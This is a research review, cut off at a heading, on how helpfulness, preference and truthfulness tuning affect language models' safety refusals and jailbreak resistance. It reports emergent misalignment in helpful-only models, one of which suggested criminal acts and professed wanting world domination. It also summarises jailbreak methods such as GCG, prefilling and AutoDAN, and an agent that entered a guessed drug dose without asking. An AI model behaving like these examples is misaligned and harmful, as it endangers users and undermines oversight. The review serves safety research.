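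Training against refusal had much wider effects than the benign controls did. Several of the helpful-only models showed emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The worst, a Qwen derivative called Jinx, suggested dangerous or criminal actions to users and wrote that it wanted world domination. Most of the existing models endorsed users' delusions. Most were also hard to steer and kept helping with harmful requests despite instructions in the system prompt to refuse. In the models the researchers trained against refusal themselves, misalignment generally increased as training went on.

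Even so, the helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful prompts despite its training, and Opus 4.5 did so to some extent. When users asked Sonnet 4.5 or Jinx about a harmful answer the model had just given, it often disowned the answer. Further training on how a helpful-only model should behave reduced most of the side effects, though not the sycophancy, so removing refusal doesn't inevitably cause them.

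OpenAI reports milder effects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). It filtered refusals out of the training data for a version of GPT-4o, then rewarded the model for answering every query. The model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but showed no general misalignment. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in a narrow field did produce general misalignment, to a similar degree whether or not the model had received safety training. Fine-tuning on correct answers did not, and a few hundred benign examples were enough to realign a misaligned model.

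That repair is the clearest case of benign tuning making a model safer, but the researchers had first made the model unsafe. An ordinary chat model starts out much safer, so it has less room to improve.

These experiments suggest that what the data rewards affects safety more than further training itself does. But they don't show that preference tuning is harmless, because the benign controls used SFT and the helpful-only study measured compliance mainly on StrongREJECT's prompts. Those prompts are openly harmful requests, so testing with them could miss losses like Tülu 3's.

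### Fewer needless refusals without more jailbreaks

A developer who tunes for helpfulness usually wants fewer needless refusals. Bai and colleagues ran into this problem in 2022, when early versions of their models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The worry is that models have a single general willingness to answer, so raising it for harmless questions also raises it for harmful ones.

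Zhang and colleagues tested whether the two can be separated. They generated 16,000 prompts that look harmful but aren't, across 44 categories, and wrote training answers with the help of other models. The answers point out a safe and an unsafe reading of the question, answer the safe one in detail and advise caution about the other. The team fine-tuned base models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 of the new examples, and compared the results.

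Over-refusal fell sharply. Llama 3 8B's share of acceptable answers rose from 57% to 99% on the team's own harmless test prompts, and from 45% to 65% on the hard portion of OR-Bench, an over-refusal test by other researchers. Its safety on AdvBench stayed at 100%.

For jailbreaks, they ran up to four automated attacks on three models, using 200 harmful prompts. This table gives the attack success rates without and with the new examples.

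| Attack success rate (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (adds an optimized string of characters) | 51.5 → 45.5 | 46.5 → 46.0 | – |
| Prefilling (starts the model's answer for it) | 33.5 → 27.5 | 40.0 → 31.5 | 49.0 → 48.5 |
| AutoDAN, simple version (mutates the prompt) | 79.0 → 75.5 | 87.5 → 86.5 | 84.0 → 79.5 |
| AutoDAN, hierarchical version | 87.0 → 84.5 | 91.0 → 90.0 | 86.0 → 79.0 |

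All eleven jailbreak success rates fell. With only 200 prompts, no single drop is clearly larger than chance, so the safest reading is that jailbreaks became no more successful. The models were also easy to jailbreak before tuning, and a success rate that starts at nearly 90% can't rise much.

The scoring also makes the method look slightly better than it is. Zhang and colleagues count a cautious partial answer as a success on both harmless and harmful prompts, and the new examples teach that kind of answer. A model that gave one to every question would score perfectly on both sets of prompts.

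Still, the experiment is evidence that refusals of harmful and harmless requests don't have to rise and fall together. But it used SFT on answers that reasoned explicitly about safety, so it doesn't show that preference tuning aimed at other goals leaves safety intact. During DPO, Tülu 3 improved on harmless questions but became less resistant to jailbreaks. A model may be able to improve on the first without losing the second, but perhaps only if its training answers keep distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

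### Safety training that persisted in agents

The most direct evidence that safety survives comes from agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as email, file storage or medical records. In *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 such tasks in which a second language model simulates the tools' responses so that the agent can't do any real damage. Plaut expected training for helpfulness to sharply reduce safety, as others had found in chat models.

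Safety means something different here. In one task, a user asked to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B looked up the existing orders, guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and entered it in the record. A judge gave the model 3 out of 3 for helpfulness and 1 out of 3 for safety. After safety training, the same model asked the user to confirm the dose, and scored 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety.

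The agent has no reason to refuse the request. In another task, it must send firefighters to a burning building, and refusing would be one of the most dangerous things it could do. A safe agent checks the facts and asks before it takes a risky step, whereas a safe chatbot mostly has to recognize bad requests. Skill at one doesn't seem to carry over to the other. The open-weight models that Plaut tested, including those that their developers had trained to be safe, scored badly on ToolEmu because they typically acted at the first opportunity.

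Since these models had little safety to lose, Plaut first had to put some in. The procedure ran as follows:

1. Plaut collected 3,888 attempts at the tasks from 27 models, counting compressed versions separately. Two judge models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.
2. Each preference pair consisted of two attempts at the same task whose scores differed by at least 2 points. Safety pairs ignored helpfulness, and helpfulness pairs ignored safety.
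3. Four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 and NeMo 12B) went through DPO on safety pairs and then on helpfulness pairs. The safety-trained model served as the reference model for the helpfulness stage.
4. Each run used half the tasks for training and the other half for testing, and Plaut repeated it with three random seeds. If one judge had supplied the training scores, the other marked the test, so that a model couldn't gain by learning one judge's quirks.

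Because safety did not count in the helpfulness pairs, an attempt in which the model guessed a dose and completed the task could be preferred to one in which it stopped to ask. On the scale above, the data is closest to compliance-rewarding, although the requests are mostly legitimate.

Plaut measured survival as a fraction:

$$\text{persistence}=\frac{\text{Safety}(S\to H)-\text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S)-\text{Safety}(H)}$$

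*S* is a model after safety training only, *H* is a model after helpfulness training only, and *S → H* is a model after safety training followed by helpfulness training. A persistence of 1 means that the second stage removed none of the safety benefit of the first, and 0 means that it removed all of it. For example, Phi 4 was trained with β at 0.05, which lets the model move further from its reference than the usual 0.1. Its safety score, averaged over both judges, was 2.66 after safety training only, 1.55 after helpfulness training only and 2.39 after both in sequence. Persistence is therefore (2.39 − 1.55) / (2.66 − 1.55), or 0.76, so about three-quarters of the safety gain survived.

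The average over the four models was 84%. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported 90% for three models at the same setting. Part of the drop comes from adding NeMo 12B, which had a persistence of about 79%, and part from slightly lower figures for the other three models. The August version also changed "Persists" in the title to "May Persist".

The averages below, calculated from Plaut's scores with β at 0.05, give reasons for that caution.

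| Training | Safety (0–3) | Helpfulness (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

Training for helpfulness alone didn't make the models more helpful. When it followed safety training, it recovered 0.14 of the 0.73 points of helpfulness lost in that stage, and safety fell by 0.15 points. Plaut acknowledges that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective, and these numbers make that a serious possibility. The formula can't distinguish safety that withstands further training from safety that persisted because the further training was weak.

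The order of training hardly mattered either. Models trained on safety first, helpfulness first or both at once ended within about a tenth of a point of each other on both scores. A simple explanation is that the safety pairs changed the models a lot and the helpfulness pairs didn't, whichever came first. If safety training were especially hard to undo, one would expect the models that received it first to stand out more.

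DPO holds a model close to its reference, which might have kept the second stage from doing much, but Plaut rules out this explanation because the same constraint applied in the first stage and safety still rose by a full point. In the first version of the paper, Plaut suggests instead that safety training may move a model to a region where it is also close to the best it can do on helpfulness, so moving away would gain little. This is hard to reconcile with the models' helpfulness score, which was 2.22 before either stage and only 1.62 after both.

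Across all the training schedules, models that gained safety lost helpfulness, and the relationship was roughly linear (R² = 0.77, so the line accounts for about three-quarters of the variation). GPT-5 mini scored above 2.2 on both measures with either judge, so it is possible to do well on both in this benchmark. The small models did not come close to those scores, even when they were trained on both goals together and the training data included GPT-5 mini's attempts. Some of the trade-off may come from the rubric. A risky action that fails usually counts as harmless, so an agent that gets less done can look safer. After training for helpfulness, Llama lost 0.3 points of helpfulness and gained 0.3 points of safety, which suggests that it became less competent rather than more careful.

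The same scores contain weak evidence that safety can improve. Training on helpfulness pairs from GPT-5 mini's ratings raised safety in all four models, by 0.16 to 0.34 points. With Qwen 3 32B's ratings, safety fell slightly in three of the four. GPT-5 mini had given its highest average helpfulness ratings to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5, which were also among the safest models it rated, so the attempts it favored as helpful may also have been somewhat cautious. The judges that marked the tests also differed, which could explain part of the gap.

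### Longer and repeated tuning

Plaut's helpfulness stage made one pass over pairs from 72 tasks and trained only a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA). Ai2 used far more data for Tülu 3. Developers also tune the same model several times, and their customers may tune it again. If every round preserved 84% of the remaining safety gain, 42% would be left after five rounds and 17% after ten. The constant rate of loss is a guess, and the loss could just as well level off once the easily changed behavior has gone.

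The little evidence on dose weakly suggests that more safety is lost when tuning has more freedom to change the model. Plaut repeated the experiment with LoRA weights of four times the rank, which gives training more room to alter the model. Persistence was then 92% with β at 0.1 and 80% with β at 0.05, with confidence intervals that just overlap. At the lower rank, persistence was 84% for both settings.

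The 32B Olmo 3 Think model became safer during extended reinforcement learning, so longer training doesn't necessarily reduce safety. Misalignment increased during helpful-only training because the data rewarded harmful compliance, so that result is little evidence about long runs on harmless data such as recipes and algebra.

The objection about short training does point to a problem with comparing the two sides' best evidence. Tülu 3's safety losses also came from a single DPO stage, but that stage made the model more capable, whereas Plaut's helpfulness stage brought little improvement and only a small loss of safety. If safety losses grow with how much the tuning changes the model, a high persistence figure is reassuring only when the tuning did what its developer wanted.

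## The view that the effect depends on the data, the training objective and the amount of training

On this view, general preference tuning can make a model more or less safe, depending on which answers the data rewards, which loss function the developer minimizes, and how long and how aggressively training runs. For example, tuning on the LMArena votes and tuning on HH-RLHF should have opposite effects on safety, because the two datasets mostly reward opposite responses to dangerous requests. The teacher-gap explanation of Tülu 3's safety losses was an attempt to use the data to predict whether safety would rise or fall, but it did little better than guessing.

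Any result is consistent with the claim that the effect depends on the data, the training objective and the amount of training. To support this view, an experiment has to change one factor, hold the others fixed and show that safety changes in a direction researchers could have predicted. Few studies meet all three conditions.

### One dataset, five measures

Li and colleagues tuned three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and the original 7B Llama on about 100,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a mixed dataset. They first trained each model on the chosen answers with SFT, then trained one copy with DPO and another with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. All four were small base models from 2023 with no earlier safety training, so the results are now mostly of historical interest and can't show how general tuning affects a model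 that already refuses harmful requests.

The table compares the tuned models with the base models, averaged over all four.

| Measure | Test | Change | Stage responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Say whether an action is wrong (983 actions, all wrong) | Errors fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO | SFT first, then PPO and DPO |
| Stereotypes | Agree or disagree with 1,152 biased statements | Agreement rose from under 40% to over 80% | Mostly SFT |
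| Truthfulness | Pick the true answer to 817 TruthfulQA questions | Accuracy fell by about a quarter | Mostly SFT |
| Privacy | Keep personal details secret when asked for them (1,800 prompts) | Leaks rose by about 12% | Mostly PPO and DPO |
| Toxicity | Continue about 1,200 sentences that tend to turn toxic | No clear change | Slight rise in SFT, slight fall in PPO and DPO |

The toxicity result shows that two training stages can have opposite effects with the same data. An automatic detector rated 5.7% of the chosen answers as highly toxic, and SFT teaches a model to imitate all the chosen answers, including those. The rate was higher among the rejected answers, at 8.6%, so the comparisons in PPO and DPO then steered the model away from toxic language.

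Privacy is the only measure that got worse mainly because of the preference stage. Li and colleagues suggest that the models learned from the helpfulness pairs to comply with the user's most recent request. In their example, the system prompt instructs the model to keep phone numbers private. The user then lists four people's numbers and asks for one back. The user already has the number, so a "leak" exposes nothing, and the test mainly measures which of two conflicting instructions the model follows.

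The one clear improvement, in ethics, may not be a side effect, because HH-RLHF also covers harmlessness, and Li and colleagues expected ethics to be the measure closest to the dataset's purpose. But in one of the dataset's pairs, a user asks how to steal an identity, and neither answer refuses. One recommends malware, and the other asks how the user plans to do it. Li and colleagues estimate that this pair made the ethics score worse. Training on the helpfulness comparisons alone would show how much of the overall gain was incidental.

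A simpler explanation for both the ethics gain and the increase in bias could be that tuning made "yes" answers more likely regardless of the question. The ethics prompt describes an action and asks whether it is morally wrong, while the bias prompt gives a stereotype and asks whether the model agrees. Both end "Between Yes and No, I choose". Every action in the ethics test is wrong, so a model that always said "yes" would get a perfect ethics score, but it would also get the worst possible bias score. After tuning, the share of "yes" answers rose from about 43% to about 60% on ethics and more than doubled on bias, and SFT contributed to both increases.

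Li and colleagues attribute the bias result to sycophancy, which also affects released models. But sycophancy doesn't explain the change on ethics, because the ethics question doesn't express an opinion that the model could agree with. A habit of saying yes explains both changes, though perhaps not fully, because the shift on bias was more than twice as large as the shift on ethics. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test would show whether the models had learned to tell right from wrong.

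Without the ethics gain, the paper gives less support to the view that the effect of tuning has no usual direction. Three of the other four measures got worse and one stayed level, which looks more like a general decline. However, none of the five measures tests refusal, and much of the decline came from SFT.

### Conflicts within a preference dataset

A developer who tunes on HH-RLHF gives the model two goals that often conflict. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, set out to measure how much the goals in a preference dataset compete. They first train a reward model on the whole dataset and record how often it picks the right answer on each criterion, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Then they give a copy of the reward model extra training on one criterion and check how much accuracy it loses on the others. They repeat this for every criterion and average the squared losses:

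$$\mathrm{ADC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s\neq i}\big(\min\{\bar u_{i,s}-u_s,\;0\}\big)^2$$

Here *n* is the number of criteria, *u_s* is the accuracy on criterion *s* before the extra training, and *ū_{i,s}* is the accuracy on *s* after extra training on criterion *i*. ADC stands for "alignment dimension conflict". Gains count as zero, so an improvement on one criterion can't offset a loss on another.

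HH-RLHF scored 85. The square root of that is about 9, meaning that extra training on either helpfulness or harmlessness typically lowered accuracy on the other by about 9 points. UltraFeedback, a general dataset with four criteria, scored 67, or about 8 points. Wu and colleagues then had GPT-4 re-sort the UltraFeedback pairs under six new criteria that they expected to conflict less: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. With their own sampling method, which gives more weight to criteria on which the reward model lags, the new dataset scored 11, or about 3 points.

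They also measured how often each reward model scored a jailbroken answer above a safe one. The HH-RLHF model initially did so in 46.2% of cases. Extra training on helpfulness raised the rate by 6.2 points, and extra training on harmlessness lowered it by 22.5. For the UltraFeedback model, training on instruction-following raised the rate by 8.5 points according to the results table, though the text gives 10.4. Instruction-following is also one of the four criteria on which GPT-4o rated the answers for Tülu 3.

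The most useful result for this view comes from training on criteria other than safety. Extra training on empathy lowered the jailbreak rate by almost 12 points, while extra training on accuracy raised it by nearly 4. So the criterion a developer emphasizes can make a model more or less safe, even if nobody chose it for that purpose.

But reward models only score answers, and these were unreliable on safety to begin with, scoring the jailbroken answer higher almost half the time. The effects were much smaller in language models. Fine-tuning on the everyday instructions in Dolly raised the rate of harmful answers by about 12 points. When the reward model behind the language model had received extra training on a single criterion, the rate rose further, by an average of 1.7 points for HH-RLHF, 1.4 for UltraFeedback and 0.4 for the re-sorted data. On these figures, conflict among the criteria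 accounts for only a small part of the loss of safety.

### Six objectives on the same tasks

Vennemeyer and colleagues kept the tasks, models and optimizer settings the same and changed the loss function. They compared SFT and DPO with four alternatives:

- **Conditional fine-tuning** puts a "safe" or "unsafe" marker before each prompt, and the model also sees a marker when it is in use.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction to misbehave to half of the training prompts, so that the model associates bad behavior with an explicit request for it.
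- **Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO)** adds a comparison between chosen and rejected answers to the ordinary SFT loss.
- **KL regularization** adds a penalty for moving away from the original model, like the second term of the RLHF objective.

The experiments used LoRA to train models on up to 800,000 tokens of school maths, engineering, law or cybersecurity, then tested them with five jailbreaks from StrongREJECT. Most of the results are for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, the training objective made little difference to the attack success rate. Between 200,000 and 400,000 tokens, the rates diverged, rising most steeply under SFT and DPO. The pattern was broadly similar in four other models from the Gemma and Qwen families.

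ORPO had the lowest ASR at the largest token counts, but it also improved maths accuracy less. At 800,000 tokens, ORPO had an ASR of 8.7% and a maths accuracy of 60.0%, while inoculation prompting had an ASR of 9.3% and an accuracy of 73.5%. Choosing ORPO would therefore lower accuracy by 13.5 points and ASR by only 0.6 points, which could be noise. ORPO may look safer partly because it changed the model less. A fairer comparison would stop each run at the same accuracy rather than the same number of tokens.

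The training data also differed more than the term "matched" implies. Some of the rejected answers were unsafe, so DPO and ORPO trained the model directly against unsafe answers, while SFT and KL regularization did not. ORPO's advantage over SFT may therefore come from the unsafe answers and not from the loss function.

Comparing ORPO with DPO avoids that problem, because both learned from pairs of safe and unsafe answers. ASR still rose under DPO much as it did under SFT, so unsafe rejected answers evidently don't protect a model by themselves. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that the SFT term in ORPO anchors the model to good answers, whereas DPO only trains the model to rank the chosen answer above the rejected one. Their DPO formula, as printed, omits the reference model. If the code omits it too, the comparison is weak evidence about standard DPO, in which the reference model limits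 drift.

The averages over all training budgets are harder to reconcile with the paper's conclusions. This table gives them for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with margins of error between 1.0 and 1.9 points.

| Average ASR (%) | Maths | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| DPO | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
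| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| ORPO | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| KL regularization | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |

The differences between objectives are within the margins of error on engineering, law and cybersecurity, but not on maths. KL regularization has the highest average ASR on maths, 3 points above SFT, yet the abstract lists it with ORPO as an objective that substantially limits vulnerability. The averages include the small budgets, which would dilute an advantage that appeared only at larger ones. But dilution would not put KL regularization last unless it also did much worse than the others at some budget, and the paper reports little difference at the small ones. Inoculation prompting also has a higher ASR than SFT on maths, although the text describes its ASR as the same or lower.

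The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001, so it may have barely restrained the model, which could explain the poor result. The printed formula also subtracts the penalty from the loss, which would reward drift, but this is probably a typo. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether a strong penalty would protect a model.

The objectives also ranked differently when Vennemeyer and colleagues measured how often the models gave answers typical of the "Dark Triad" traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). At 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, SFT and inoculation prompting increased such answers, while ORPO and KL regularization had almost no effect. An objective can thus limit jailbreaks without preventing other changes in behavior, and it seems possible for one to prevent other changes without limiting jailbreaks.

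### How long the training runs

If ASR rises with every additional token, small differences between objectives could become large in a commercial model. Even if each pair had only 100 tokens, Tülu 3's DPO stage used more than 30 times as many tokens as the largest budget in these experiments.

Results differ on whether more training does more damage to safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that Qi and colleagues saw harmfulness fall slightly between one and five passes over the data, while another team saw it generally rise.

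A newer experiment suggests that both can happen in a single run. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used SFT with LoRA to train four chat models on five benign datasets. They tested each model after each of five passes through the data, using 1,840 plain harmful questions and Meta's Llama Guard as the judge. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes and less common after that. By the end, the two 8B models were about as safe as when they started. Accuracy on the task usually kept improving, so a developer would normally keep the last version, which was often safer than an earlier one. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety recovers.

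The next table gives the share of harmful answers before tuning, and after it for the version with the highest accuracy.

| Harmful answers (%) | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| After school maths | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| After science questions | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |

This is good evidence that benign tuning can make a model either safer or less safe. Tuning on the same maths problems cut harmful answers by two-thirds in one model and slightly increased them in another, and the 8B Llama model became less safe after tuning on maths but safer after tuning on science. The model's safety before tuning also matters, since the least safe model improved the most.

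Some of the largest apparent changes were artifacts. After training on multiple-choice questions with single-letter answers, Qwen3 4B often replied to harmful questions with a single letter. Llama Guard classified many of these replies as unsafe, which raised the measured rate of harmful answers to 48.7%, even though a single letter gives an attacker nothing useful. The choice of test questions could also reverse a result. After tuning on maths, the 8B Llama model's rate of harmful answers was well below its starting level on SORRY-Bench but above it on another set of harmful prompts.

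Different amounts of training may explain why the model recovered here, while Vennemeyer and colleagues found a steady rise under SFT with the same 8B Llama model and maths dataset. The dataset has 7,473 training problems, and one pass takes about a million tokens by a rough estimate. The longest runs by Vennemeyer and colleagues would then have ended before the first pass was over, when harmfulness was still rising in the other experiment. The tests also differed, with one team using jailbreaks and the other plain requests. A model could recover its refusals of plain requests and remain easier to jailbreak, as the results for Tülu 3 suggest.

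### Whether poor training settings are to blame

Besides the number of passes over the data, a developer chooses the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size, which is the number of examples averaged for each update. With a high learning rate and small batches, the updates are large and noisy. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that such settings, rather than any inherent conflict between safety and usefulness, cause much of the damage that earlier studies reported.

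They began with the settings that Qi and colleagues had used and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on Dolly, after which the model complied with 16.0% of AdvBench's harmful requests, as measured by a search for refusal phrases. They then varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes through the data and the number of batches combined before each update. With the best combination, the compliance rate fell to 4.6%, and the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of how well it follows instructions, rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. With Alpaca, the compliance rate fell from 18.5% to 8.1%, but the MT-Bench score also fell, from 4.98 to 4.67.

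Longer training also did less harm at a lower learning rate. At a high learning rate, the attack success rate (ASR) was high early on and stayed there. At a lower one, it fell from 15.6% to 8.6% with more passes over the data, and usefulness held steady. This decline fits the recovery that Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw.

Kim and colleagues explain these results with the idea of a "safety basin", a region around the original weights in which the model still refuses. To test its width, they added random noise to the weights, and refusals disappeared while usefulness declined only gradually. Their fine-tuned models also tended to have a higher ASR the further their weights had moved from the original ones. If this explanation is right, a developer can often teach a model a new task without leaving the basin, as long as the training steps are small and steady.

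They also propose keeping a running average of the weights during training, which reduced ASR to 2.7% on Dolly. They attribute the benefit to the original weights that remain in the average. That seems doubtful, because at their recommended setting the average keeps only a quarter of its old value at each update. Taken literally, the formula reduces the original weights' share of the average to about a millionth after ten updates. The method may instead work simply by smoothing the steps.

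Bad training settings could explain why some teams report severe safety losses from data that seems harmless to others. They may also have affected Vennemeyer and colleagues' comparison of six objectives, which used batches of only two examples. But Kim and colleagues' results show that settings can't be the whole explanation. When they replaced Dolly with a similar number of examples from ORCA, another general instruction dataset, ASR was 0%, and it was only 0.2% with 50,000 examples. MT-Bench scores were also higher than with Dolly. They measured ORCA's similarity to safety data as 0.013 on a scale that runs to 1, which they consider too low to explain the difference.

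Better settings did much less against jailbreaks. On the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, they lowered ASR after tuning on Dolly from 57.5% to 48.9% for Llama 2, from 83.1% to 66.7% for a 3B Qwen model and from 80.0% to 65.7% for a small Phi model. Without the rates before fine-tuning, it is unclear how much of the remaining weakness fine-tuning caused. The three models' scores on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts also fell, by 5 to 9 points, so part of the improvement may come from over-refusal.

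These experiments used SFT, and the best learning rate for SFT may be wrong for DPO. Training settings also don't change which answer a preference pair rewards. If the chosen answer helps someone find a drug dealer, a smaller learning rate would only slow the model's movement towards it.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) connects the arguments about data and training settings. It reports that safety declines during benign fine-tuning because the weights gradually drift in directions associated with harmful answers, and that some training examples contribute more to this drift than others. If so, the direction in which the weights move would matter more than how far they move, and the data helps determine that direction.

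There is also a theoretical argument that good settings cannot remove the problem. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on how much safety a developer can preserve while improving a model at a task, even with training methods that take safety into account. These limits depend on how similar the datasets are and how much their contexts overlap, so in this theory too, the size of the loss depends on the data. The limits are also compatible with Kim and colleagues' claim that many developers fall well short of the best possible result.

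Developers can use better settings only if they measure safety while choosing them. Kim and colleagues found theirs by trial and error while tracking ASR. Several combinations scored about the same on usefulness but differed widely in ASR, so a developer who looked only at usefulness would have had no reason to prefer the safer ones.

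## Does training for truthfulness strengthen or weaken refusal?

Developers who tune a model for truthfulness want it to get facts right and stop making things up. This training could plausibly strengthen or weaken refusal. Models may invent facts and help with harmful requests for the same reason, a tendency to give the user an answer even when they shouldn't. If so, training that reduces this tendency should also make them harder to misuse. But refusing often means withholding accurate information, so a model that has learned to give accurate information may also explain how to make a weapon.

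Both could be right about different kinds of training. A model can become more truthful by recalling the correct answer more often or by admitting that it doesn't know, and only the second resembles refusing.

### Evidence that truthfulness weakens refusal

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* that more truthful models refuse less. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a Meta chat model that refuses nearly all openly harmful requests, and applied two published methods that make a model more truthful while it runs, without retraining it. Inference-time intervention (ITI) finds attention heads (the parts of a model that carry information between tokens) whose activity correlates with true answers, and strengthens that activity. TruthX finds a "truthful" direction among the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to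 each token) and shifts them along it. Both methods raised the model's TruthfulQA score, but also its attack success rate (ASR) on the harmful requests in AdvBench and StrongREJECT.

Mahmoud and colleagues also applied ITI to three Llama 2 chat models. The attack success rate was 26% on AdvBench and 14% on StrongREJECT for the 7B model, 9% and 24% for the 13B model, and 21% and 8% for the 70B model. They list no rates for the unedited models, but those rates were probably close to zero because Llama 2 refused so readily.

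They then tested whether a single direction could produce the whole effect. They trained a minimal LoRA module on TruthfulQA questions paired with wrong answers to get a "hallucination direction", then steered the model by adding a multiple of that direction to the activations. Negative multiples push the model away from false answers.

| Steering strength | TruthfulQA accuracy (%) | AdvBench ASR (%) | StrongREJECT ASR (%) |
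|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 10.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0 (no steering) | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| −1 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| −2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| −3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| −4 | 23.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 |
| −5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

Up to a strength of −2, the harm is slight, but accuracy rises by only 1.2 of the 11.7 points it eventually gains. The rest of the gain comes at −3 and beyond, where refusal collapses. The severe harm matters even though it occurs only at extreme settings, because this method needs those settings for most of its benefit.

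The steered model was more willing to answer, but it's less clear that it had become more truthful in any useful sense. In the showcase example, a user asks about race and crime. The ordinary model refuses, while the steered one lists crime rates for six groups and attributes them to the FBI. The rates include 3,444.6, 5,444.6, 2,444.9 and 1,344.9 per 100,000 people, figures so alike that the model almost certainly made them up.

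The sample answers also suggest that the ASR overstates the harm. Two of the answers from the model steered along the hallucination direction open with "I'm't excited" and "I'm'd be happy", a sign that strong steering had damaged the model's English. One of the "successful attacks" under ITI is a guide to lighting a campfire in a fire pit. The judge was a version of Llama Guard, from the same family of classifiers that labeled many single-letter answers unsafe in the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues. Still, most of the printed answers comply with a harmful request, so refusal clearly failed.

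### The shared attention heads and the proposed repair

Mahmoud and colleagues explain the trade-off by an overlap inside the model. They switched off one attention head at a time and measured how much this lowered the probability of a wrong answer compared with a right one:

$$C_h(x)=\big[\log P(\text{wrong})-\log P_{-h}(\text{wrong})\big]-\big[\log P(\text{right})-\log P_{-h}(\text{right})\big]$$

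*P* is the probability under the intact model and *P₋ₕ* is the probability with head *h* switched off. If *C* is positive, the head supports the wrong answer, and the researchers call it a hallucination head. To find refusal heads, they repeated the procedure with harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. Some heads turned up in both searches, and steering towards truthfulness reduced the influence of both kinds. When they suppressed the 20 heads that overlapped most, the attack success rate (ASR) rose sharply.

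That last experiment shows that the 20 heads contribute to refusal, but not that the overlap is why truthfulness steering does harm. Showing that would require a comparison with refusal heads that play no part in hallucination. The overlap may also be partly an artifact. In both searches, the model saw two options labeled A and B and had to reply with one letter, so a head that merely helps the model choose between lettered options could matter in both, regardless of their content. The refusal search also used only the 157 StrongREJECT prompts on which steering had already broken the model's refusals, which favors heads that steering affects.

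The proposed repair is for fine-tuning. Mahmoud and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features, and use it to pick out features that go with refusal but not with hallucination. At each training step they remove the part of the update that would disturb those features:

$$g^{\perp}=g-\Pi_{S}(g)$$

Here *g* is the update that ordinary training would make, and Π_S(*g*) is the part of it in the space *S* of refusal features. They tested the method by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct on multiple-choice commonsense questions.

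| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Commonsense accuracy (%) | TruthfulQA, multiple choice (%) | AdvBench ASR (%) | StrongREJECT ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.8 | 34.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary SFT | 59.2 | 34.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| SFT with LoRA | 80.8 | 33.2 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| With refusal features protected | 82.7 | 36.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

The method worked well here, even when a tenth of the training data was harmful. In that case, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 4.0%, compared with 55.2% for LoRA alone. Protecting randomly chosen features instead gave a rate of 40.0%, so the choice of features matters.

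But the same table does not fit well with Mahmoud and colleagues' theory that benign fine-tuning weakens refusal by suppressing the hallucination heads. If they are right, the models that lost refusals should have become more truthful, but their TruthfulQA scores stayed level or fell, and the only model that improved was the one that kept its refusals. In Qwen 2.5 7B, LoRA tuning likewise lowered the TruthfulQA score from 47.3% to 43.8%, while ASR rose slightly on both harmful benchmarks. Refusal can therefore weaken without any gain in truthfulness, at least in ordinary fine-tuning.

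### Whether truthfulness is what does the damage

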